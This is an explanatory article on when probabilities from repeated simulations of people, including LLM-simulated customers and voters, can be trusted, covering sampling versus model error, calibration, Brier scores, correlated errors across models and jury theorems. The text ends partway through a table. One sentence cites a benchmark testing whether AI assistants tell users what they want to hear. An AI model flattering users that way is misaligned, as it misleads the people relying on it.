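# Turning repeated simulations of people into probabilities: when the numbers can be trusted

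## What does it mean to get a probability from simulated people?

A simulation of people is a computer program that imitates how individuals decide and act, so that a company or a campaign can see how people might respond before they do. Most of these programs involve chance, so the simulated people may behave differently from one run to the next. Researchers and companies therefore run the program many times, count how often something happens, and report the share of runs as a probability.

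Suppose a shop wants to know whether a customer will accept an offer. Its software simulates the customer's reply 1,000 times, 730 of the runs end in a purchase, and the screen shows 73%. A run, or rollout, is one complete simulated course of events, and the share of runs in which an outcome occurs is called the simulation frequency. The 73% correctly describes what the software did, but no real customer took part in the runs, so they cannot establish whether 73 out of 100 real customers would buy.

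### How a run works

The older method is the agent-based model. *Systems modeling and simulation applications for critical care medicine* describes it as a simulation involving chance, in which individual decision-makers follow simple rules and their local interactions produce patterns that are often hard to foresee. For the shop, a modeller might write a rule that each week a customer buys with probability 0.10, plus 0.05 for each friend who already owns the product. Each week, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every customer who has not yet bought, and records a purchase if the number falls below that customer's probability. Each purchase raises the probabilities for the buyer's friends the following week, and the run continues until an end date the modeller has chosen. The next run starts with the same customers and rules but uses fresh random numbers.

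All the variation between runs therefore comes from the random draws, whose probabilities the modeller chose from data or by guesswork. Small changes to the rules or starting conditions can have large effects later. For that reason, according to *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, agent-based models are often better suited to exploring possible mechanisms than to predicting real behaviour.

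With a language model, a text prompt replaces the hand-written rule. The prompt describes a person's age, income and where they live (the "persona"), and then the offer. A model prompted to answer as that person would is a simulated respondent. The model writes its reply one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a second run can produce a different reply. A person or program must then code the reply as "bought" or "did not buy".

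The way simulated answers are coded as numbers can greatly change the resulting probability. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had models play the consumers in 57 real surveys, with 9,300 human responses, that asked how likely people were to buy personal care products on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked for just a number, the models mostly gave 3, while most of the humans had given 4 or 5. On an index where 1 means the model and human answers have identical distributions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.26. When it wrote a sentence instead and a second copy of the model rated that sentence, the index rose to 0.72. It reached 0.88 when software compared the sentence with five reference statements, one for each rating, and spread the answer across the ratings according to closeness in meaning. A tool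 that counted every 4 or 5 as a sale would show very different percentages under these methods, even with the same model, personas and products.

Some systems combine language models with conventional rules. In *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household with an income of 6,000 yuan a month and 3,000 yuan in cash can put off a 20,000-yuan purchase, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. A trained model picks the option, and ordinary accounting code then calculates the household's cash, debt and spending month by month.

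Repeated runs of the same simulation sometimes differ a good deal and sometimes not at all. *FIGS (2026)*, a test of whether AI assistants tell users what they want to hear, includes pairs of rollouts from the same scenario, and the two conversations in a pair received different pass/fail verdicts on that trait 29% of the time. But when *Certain but not Probable? (2025)* gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat a coin flip, both models answered "heads" in every sample. A tool that turned those runs into a probability would show 100%. Both models could presumably have stated that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but their sampled answers did not match that probability.

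For one-word answers, repeated runs are unnecessary. *SimBench (2025)* reads the probabilities of the answer options directly from models trained only to continue text, and asks models trained to follow instructions to write out a whole distribution. Sampling a thousand answers would approximate the directly read probabilities, with some noise, and would add no information about customers.

### What the 73% refers to

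The number on the screen could be a forecast of several different things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The probability may be the share of a population who will do something. For example, it may mean that 73% of all customers like this one will buy. To test that, the shop makes the offer to a new group of real customers and compares the share who buy with the predicted 73%.

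The probability may instead concern one named person. A correct group share doesn't establish that person's chance, because a group of 100 in which 73 buy could consist of people who each have a 73% chance, or of 73 committed buyers and 27 people who would never buy. Testing an individual probability therefore requires comparing simulated and real answers person by person. Researchers at Stanford did this with digital twins, simulated respondents that each draw on one real person's earlier answers or interview. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that twins of more than 1,000 people, made from two-hour interviews, reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Because the 85% is relative to each person's own consistency, a twin of someone who repeats 80% of their answers would get about 68% right.

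A simulator can accurately predict what share of a group will give each answer and still fail to predict what individuals will do. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, observes that language models can match the survey results of demographic groups but show no diversity within a group, so every simulated computer science professor in their forties who writes a blog gives the same reply. Famous people are no easier to predict, even though there is far more text about them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that the simulation company Aaru tried to model Donald Trump and Jerome Powell from decades of public statements and could not predict what they would do.

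The third possibility is that the probability refers to a single event, such as a product meeting its sales target or a candidate winning. A forecast of 73% is compatible with the event happening or not happening, so the test needs many forecasts of many events. A good forecast of a share is also not enough to give the probability of an event. Suppose a simulated electorate gives one of two candidates 52% of the vote. If forecasts of that kind typically miss by 3 percentage points (one standard deviation, with errors on a bell curve), that candidate has about a 75% chance of winning. If they typically miss by 1 point, the chance is about 98%. The size of the typical miss has to come from past elections.

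The polling organisation Gallup is testing simulated respondents and examines some of these questions separately. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe checks at the level of the respondent, the survey and the population. These checks would not test forecasts of events, even if the results were good on all three.

### Where the errors come from

Sampling error comes from using a finite number of runs. For a frequency p from n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 730 out of 1,000 is 1.4 percentage points. Another batch of 1,000 runs would usually give a frequency between 70% and 76%. With 100,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.14 points. Halving it always takes four times as many runs, but computing time is inexpensive, so users can make this error as small as they like by doing more runs.

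Errors can also come from the inputs. The facts about the simulated people may be wrong, out of date, or about the wrong thing. Ned Koh, a co-founder of Aaru, gave Roytburg an example from a wealth survey by the accounting firm EY. In the survey, 82% of respondents expected to keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, but Koh said only 20% to 30% of heirs do. A simulation that treated the survey answers as behaviour would start about 50 points too high in every run. Aaru's simulated respondents came out at roughly 40%, which is closer but still above Koh's range.

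Model error is the gap between what the model would give after infinitely many runs and the truth. Bad inputs also contribute to this gap, but they are worth treating separately because better data can correct them. The rest of the gap remains even when every fact in the prompt is right.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines a case close to the shop's, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation up to some point, had it write the customer's next message, and used a second model to label both the real and simulated messages. For customers who eventually paid, the labels nearly agreed. For those who did not, simulated messages showed resistance 13.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% for real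 messages, and deliberation 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.9%. When real customers were busy, or said no thanks and went silent, the simulated ones asked about the price.

Telling the model that it might be bored or impatient hardly narrowed the difference between payers and non-payers, and mostly moved the error onto the payers. Chen's simulated customers did not invent purchases, and the test covered single messages rather than whole sales, so it can't be used to estimate how far off a 73% would be. The test does show that simulated customers resist too little, and a tool that runs the same simulated customer 1,000 times repeats that error in every run.

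More runs reduce only sampling error. All the runs share one model and one set of inputs, so averaging doesn't remove the errors they have in common. In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated the purchase decisions of 12 million households, which puts the sampling error of any overall share below 0.02 percentage points. In a separate test against the recorded spending of 1,060 real households, a larger model from the same family underestimated average spending by 19.7%.

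### How to score a stated probability

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. One event is not enough to check this. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it fell about half the time.

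Calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated but of little use. Sharpness is the tendency to state probabilities near 0 or 1. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, explains that sharpness is a property of the forecast only. A forecast can therefore be sharp and wrong, and the coin-flipping models were as sharp as possible. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R (2022)* repeats the usual advice from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, which is to be as sharp as one can while staying calibrated.

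The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. For each event, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and square it; the score is the average, and lower is better. Suppose ten events, of which seven happen, and a forecaster who gives the same probability every time:

| Stated probability | Penalty for each of the 7 that happen | Penalty for each of the 3 that do not | Brier score |
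|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who says 95% favors the more likely outcome but still scores worse on average than one who always says 50%. Saying 90% would score the same as saying 50%. In this example the score equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², where p is the stated probability and 0.7 is the true frequency, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between them.

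Squaring is what keeps the forecaster honest. With plain differences, saying 100% every time would score 0.30 and saying 70% would score 0.42, and exaggeration would pay. Kolassa makes the point in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, and calls a score "proper" if it rewards correct probabilities. Brier had put it less formally: a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier's original version adds up the penalties for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones.)

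Sharper forecasts score better when they reflect real knowledge. Suppose 14 of 20 events happen. A forecaster who says 70% for all of them scores 0.21. Another gives ten events a 90% chance, of which nine happen, and the other ten a 50% chance, of which five happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.17. A model can get the overall level right while losing much of its ability to tell good products from bad ones, as happened in the study by Maier and colleagues. When they removed the personal details from the prompts of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, its answers matched the human distribution even better, at 0.91, but its ranking of the products fell from 92% to 50% of the attainable correlation with the human ranking.

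Tests on past events also risk training-data leakage, because the model's training data may include the outcome or reports of it. A good score can then reflect recall, and Stafford explains in *Predicting human behaviour* that recall is no reason to trust the model on a new case.

### Who sells and uses simulated people

Simile, a Palo Alto start-up whose founders include researchers behind the Stanford twins, makes the broadest claims. Simile's *The Simulation Company* announces a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale", and says that customers use simulations to rehearse earnings calls and model litigation outcomes. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study why patients do not take their medicine, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Investors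 valued Simile at $2 billion in July 2026. Its head of product says its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Accuracy on survey answers would help little in judging a forecast of a lawsuit, which is a single event.

Gallup, Simile's partner, is more cautious. Marlar and Ritter say the early results are close enough to human answers to justify further work, but they rule out using simulated responses for Gallup's published population estimates.

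Aaru builds populations of agents from demographic and behavioural data and uses them to forecast elections and consumer choices. Roytburg names EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer among its clients and investors. Prospective clients can give Aaru an old survey, without the answers, to rerun.

Academic systems are larger still. The 12 million households above came from a stock of 500 million synthetic personas. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a separate project for testing digital products on simulated users, built 8.3 billion persona records but ran only 18,189 trials. In a further 400 trials, the agents behaved as their personas prescribed 91.5% of the time. That figure measures how often the agents followed their descriptions, and it would be just as high even if no real person who fitted those descriptions behaved that way.

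Simile charges customers partly by the number of agents. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, told the Times. If the agents' errors were independent, a panel ten times larger would cut the sampling error to about a third, but the inputs and the model would stay the same.

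## Why do more runs stop helping?

A buyer who pays by the size of the simulated panel needs to know how much a larger panel adds. That depends on how correlated the runs' errors are. The same short calculation applies to runs of one model, a group of different models and human experts.

### The average of forecasts that share errors

Suppose n forecasts have errors that average zero over many questions. Each forecast's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two forecasts have error correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if their errors are always equal. The covariance of two errors (the average of their product) is then ρσ².

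The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

*Random Forests*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives this formula for averages of decision trees, which are simple prediction rules fitted to data. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first term, ρσ², does not depend on n. If ρ is 0, the formula reduces to σ²/n. If ρ is 1, the forecasts are copies of each other, so their average is no better than any one of them.

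The effective sample size, k, is the number of independent forecasts whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ²/k equal to the formula above and solving for k gives k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
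| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, going from 10 forecasts to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about 1.4 independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for sources whose errors follow a joint bell curve and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit for experts who state probabilities. By its measure, a group of any size is at most 1/ρ times as accurate as one expert.

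The calculation so far assumes that the errors average zero. If every forecast also has the same bias b, for example because the simulated customers resist a sales pitch too little, the average has that bias too. Its mean squared error becomes b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and more runs reduce only the σ²(1 − ρ)/n part.

Averaging more runs doesn't remove a constant bias, or an error that the runs share but that changes from question to question. If a tool is always 10 points too high, you can correct it by subtracting 10 once enough past cases have shown the pattern. If it is 10 points too high on some questions and 10 too low on others, with no visible pattern, subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

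### How independent runs can share an error

The formula also applies to runs of a single simulation, even though fresh random numbers make those runs independent given the model. Their average settles on the model's own probability, meaning the share of runs in which the event would occur if there were infinitely many, and that may differ from the true chance.

Suppose the model's own probability of a sale is 73% for one offer, where the true chance is 58%, and 40% for another, where the true chance is 55%. For someone who knows the 73%, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. Yet every run for the first offer is drawn from a probability that is 15 points too high, and every run for the second from one that is 15 points too low. In a table with a row for each of several hundred offers, the error of run 1 in one column and the error of run 2 in another, the two columns would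 be correlated. A single row can't show this correlation, so studying the 1,000 runs for one offer, however closely, will not reveal the model's error on that offer.

*Random Forests* warns of the same confusion. For a fixed training set, the trees are independent draws, so their covariance is zero. The ρ in the formula appears only over repeated draws of the training set, because all the trees in a forest depend on the same data.

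The correlation ρ between the errors of two simulation runs depends on m, the model's own probability, and s, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between that probability and the true chance across questions, assuming no overall bias. Two runs on the same question share the model's error, so the covariance of their errors is s². Each run's outcome is either 1 or 0, which adds a random variance of m(1 − m). Therefore ρ = s²/(s² + m(1 − m)).

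### The 73% worked through

For the shop's 730 purchases in 1,000 runs, the standard error of 1.4 percentage points gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. With 10,000 runs, the interval would be ±0.9 points.

Suppose also that the model's own probabilities are typically 15 points off. This figure is only for illustration, and the shop would have to learn the real one from past offers. The random draws have nothing to do with the model's error, so the two variances add, and the typical total error is √(s² + m(1 − m)/n):

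| Runs | 95% interval from sampling | Typical total error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 20.5 points | 5.2 |
| 100 | ±8.7 points | 15.6 points | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 15.1 points | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 15.0 points | 9.8 |

Sampling error equals model error when m(1 − m)/n = s², which here gives n = 0.197/0.0225, or about nine runs. Beyond that, model error is larger than sampling error. The correlation between runs is only 0.10, but it limits the effective number of independent runs to 9.8, however many are made. A thousand runs of this model therefore give less information than ten runs that each come from a different model, provided those models' errors are independent.

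When software prints "73% ± 2.8", the interval shows where the result would probably settle if the same program ran forever with the same personas, prompts and rules for coding the answers. It leaves out errors in the inputs and the model, and the effect of choosing another coding rule. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 15 points, an interval of ±2.8 contains the true chance about 14% of the time. The narrower ±0.9 interval from more runs contains it about 5% of the time, so more runs make the printed interval less trustworthy as a statement about customers. An interval that allowed for the model's errors would be about ±30 points, from 43% to the maximum of 100%.

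*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) shows the same effect in an example where a school simulates its students' answers to a yes/no question. The interval is too wide with six or fewer simulated answers, but from about 18 on it is too narrow to contain the share of real students who answer yes. The paper limits the number of simulated answers used to compute the interval, so that it stays wide enough to contain the real share.

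The same mistake can change whether a comparison is statistically significant. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges (five models with two prompts each) choose the better of two AI answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. On one set of 100 pairs, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between the systems that wrote the answers (z = 2.03), but a test that counted each pair once did not (z = 1.52). In the worst case they studied, the two tests disagreed in this way on 28% of the sets.

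### A model of errors that strike together

A variance describes the size of a typical miss, but not how often all the forecasts are wrong at once. That frequency matters to anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth, and estimating it requires a model of the joint errors.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a one-factor Gaussian copula, which links separate error rates through hidden variables that follow bell curves. Each language model j answers true-or-false questions, and for each question it has a hidden score:

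Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is a single draw that all the models share, and represents how easy or misleading the question is. ξ_j is drawn separately for each model. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Model j answers wrongly when Z_j falls below a threshold chosen to match its error rate. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold is −0.84.

When U is very low, nearly all the models fail together. If ten models were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong on about one question in 10 million. With ρ = 0.5, all ten would be wrong on about one question in 120.

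Adding models averages away the separate draws but leaves U. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ). Here α is the accuracy of each model and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is 3% at ρ = 0.2, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 19% at ρ = 0.9. (This ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores, which is higher than that of the errors themselves. With 80% accuracy, a hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29, so the two should not be swapped between formulas.)

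They tested the copula on twelve language models and 8,366 true-or-false items made from medical exam questions. After they fitted the correlations pair by pair, the copula also closely reproduced how often any given number of language models were wrong together. Their best combination used five language models and was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for the best single one.

The equation also describes repeated runs of one simulation, if U stands for whatever the simulation gets wrong about the question and ξ for the random numbers in each run. Election forecasters do something similar when they include one random shock that affects the vote in every state.

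### Juries whose members are not independent

Some users treat simulation runs as votes, so if most runs end in a purchase, they expect a purchase. The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101.

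Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their votes remain correlated if they saw the same evidence or learned to reason in the same way. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) showed that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

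An example in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) shows how badly Condorcet's theorem can fail. Alice is the better candidate. A number t is drawn uniformly at random between ε and 1, and each voter then independently votes for her with probability t. If ε is 0.2, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, as in the Condorcet example above. But a large electorate elects Alice only when t is above one half, so her chance of winning is at most 62.5%, however many people vote.

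Runs of one simulation have the same structure, with the model's probability in place of t. If the model gives the wrong outcome a probability above one half, more runs make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model gives the eventual loser of an election a 52% chance. The majority of a batch of 101 runs then favours the loser 66% of the time, and the majority of a batch of 10,000 almost always does.

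Later work examined how much dependence between votes the theorem allows. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states a result that Ladha proved in 1992. Let d be the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and let V be the variance of the number of correct votes, including all the covariances. The majority is right with probability at least d²/(V + d²). Positive correlations raise V and weaken the guarantee, while negative ones strengthen it. In an extreme case, the voters' errors always offset each other so that exactly a bare majority votes correctly. The group is then never wrong, although each member is right only slightly more than half the time.

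Ladha's bound can be very loose. For a large group of voters who are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.29, it guarantees a correct majority only 66% of the time, less often than a single voter is right. The copula gives 88% for the same accuracy and error correlation. Both figures are correct, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often a majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski with showing that different patterns of dependence can have the same pairwise correlations but very different majority accuracies. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues caution that their figure of 3.5 judges does not predict how often the majority will be right.

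The theorem's conclusion can hold despite some correlation. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large group still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This can happen in a large society where each person is in touch with only a few others, but not with runs of one model, because every pair of runs has the same covariance, s².

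Letting simulated agents talk to each other doesn't make their answers independent, and it can hide the lack of independence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites earlier work on networks that pass estimates back and forth. In these networks, an agent's estimate can come back to it as part of another agent's estimate. If the first agent treats this as new information, it counts the same observations twice and becomes overconfident.

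### When more runs do help

The first few runs make the forecast much more accurate. In the shop's example, a single run, read as a forecast of 0% or 100%, has a typical error of 47 points. Ten runs reduce that to 20.5, and 80 runs to 15.8. Averaging works best when single results are very noisy but unbiased and have little error in common. According to *Random Forests*, decision trees are like this, with correlations of 0.05 or lower. Even so, about 200 of the 2,500 trees in the chapter's test on spam e-mail would have been enough.

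In the same test, lowering the correlation also helped. A random forest, which restricts each tree to a random selection of the variables at every step, misclassified 4.88% of the e-mails, compared with 5.4% for plain averaging of trees. The equivalent for a simulation would be to vary the rules, the prompts or the underlying model from run to run. Changing only the random numbers leaves s unchanged. Whether varying the language model helps depends on how different the models' errors are.

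Rare outcomes need many runs for a different reason. If the model gives a product recall a 0.1% probability, 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no recall. Estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 runs. Those runs only make the estimate of the model's own probability more precise, so if the real probability is 0.3%, the estimate will still settle near 0.1%.

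Users may also want the whole distribution of results, for example to decide how much stock to order. If simulated weekly demand follows a bell curve, estimating the level that demand exceeds in only 5% of weeks takes about four and a half times as many runs as estimating the average with the same precision. With 20 runs, the top 5% is a single run.

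## How similar are the errors of different language models?

Splitting simulation runs across language models from several providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helps only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have found a large overlap in their mistakes on forecasting questions, numerical estimates and exam questions, although some published figures are too high.

### Forecasts of real events

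*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the same prompt and gave one probability per question. Spiro defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome and correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure, a possible sign that the answers were in their training data.

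Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models by the formula for effective sample size, though Spiro gives 1.3. Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

This comparison probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters typically miss that chance by 15 points, in unrelated directions. Their errors, computed Spiro's way, still have a correlation of 0.92, because most of each error comes from how the event happened to turn out. The figure of 1.2 is therefore a fair guide to how little averaging improves the Brier score, but a poor measure of how similar the models' mistakes are.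 A fair comparison with people would use the human correlation on the same 568 questions.

But luck doesn't explain all of the models' error. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so people who followed the news could avoid about half of the models' squared error. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

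*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, using daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When each model said either Buy or Sell, all three said Buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after a fall. Their error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The correlation is high mostly because the models agreed so often, since models that make the same call on the same stock are right or wrong together.

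If people consult the models, human crowds could pick up the same errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts (r = 0.20), but both also tended towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). A study of this size would detect an effect of the estimated size only 23% of the time, so a small influence remains possible.

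Spiro also compared the average bias of the crowd and the models on each of five topics. The two were strongly correlated on questions resolved before ChatGPT (r = 0.87), but not on later ones (r = −0.28). The correlation should have risen if people were absorbing the models' bias. Spiro concludes instead that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text. Five topics are very few to support this conclusion, and the change between the periods was not significant. Technology, where both biases were largest, had only 16 questions in the earlier period, so a few surprising outcomes could have pushed both biases the same way.

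### Estimates with a definite answer

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants of a conference drank. It has a definite answer, so chance in how an event turns out can't inflate the correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.51 million answers by 15 freely downloadable models to 529 such questions. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

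Each answer's error can be split into the model's mean error on that question and a remainder. The remainders of two runs of the same model had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03, as expected of independent runs. But the mean error, which all runs of a model share, accounted for 91% of the variance of the errors in the median model.

Different models also shared much of this mean error. Over the 105 pairs of models, the mean errors per question had an average correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate that figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. The error in a single answer also has a random part, so single answers from different models have a lower correlation, 0.59. Thirty answers from 30 different models are therefore worth 1.65 independent answers, whereas 30 answers from one model are worth 1.10.

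Averaging 30 runs of one model therefore gave a median error only 1.7% smaller than a single run's, and the best average had an error 5.4% smaller. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

Some of the shared error follows a simple pattern. Every model guessed too high for quantities below about a million and too low for larger ones. But this pattern explained only 17% of the variance in mean errors for the median model, and the models' errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after it was removed.

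These models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off. Their single answers were within about a factor of three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of the questions. The best evidence suggests that the correlations are higher for the strongest models, though they could be lower.

### Exam questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure ignores agreement on right answers, which any two good models will show. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models that answered another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

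Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. In the set of 71, the predicted agreement was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the set of 349, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared basic design 8. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get models with unusually similar errors.

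Their last test is closer to simulating people. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy, the correlation between their departures from the human ratings was about 0.65. As with the forecasting outcomes, any mistake in the human rating counts as an error that both models share.

Agreement on a wrong answer can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and found that six of them had a mistaken key or more than one correct option. Such flaws do not explain most of the overlap in the Fermi study, where an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions and removing them changed the models' mean errors per question by about 5%.

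A majority vote can fail when models make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

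The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote still beat 11 of them, so it is a reasonable choice when you don't know which model is best. But if the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

### Why the errors are alike

Shared training text is the most obvious possible cause of the similar errors, because the companies all draw on the public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about 300 writing systems, and their answers departed from the expected rates in almost the same directions. Spiro found that the models' biases matched earlier human ones, which also fits this explanation. But neither study varied the training text. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different text and compare their errors.

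After this first stage, companies fine-tune their models, which means training them further on a narrower task or on answers that people prefer. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges that came from the same base model and fine-tuning procedure, but with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the seed thus did little to make their errors independent, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the similarity came from the fine-tuning and how much from the shared base model.

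Models that search the web may also read the same articles. This cannot be the only cause, because Spiro's prompt contained only the question and its background, but it may add to the overlap. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which agents each given different evidence herded less than agents all given the same evidence.

The evidence on prompts is more direct. Fortuna and Bertalanič used two versions of their prompt, and all members of a team received the same version in a given run. These differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six of the models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali detected no such link when the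 answers were drawn independently. A common prompt therefore adds some shared error, but probably much less than the models themselves do. Spiro found a similar pattern after trying other wordings on some of the forecasting questions.

Sometimes a question is hard for every model because they all lack the same fact. Several of the hardest Colombian law questions depended on a document that the models had not received or a ruling from after their training. Adding more models that also lacked the fact would not fix the problem.

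### Which remedies reduce the shared error

The Fermi study allows a comparison of several remedies. In this table, "shared error" is the variance of the mean error per question:

| Change | Spread of answers | Shared error | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 | More than four times as wide | Down 4% | No detectable change |
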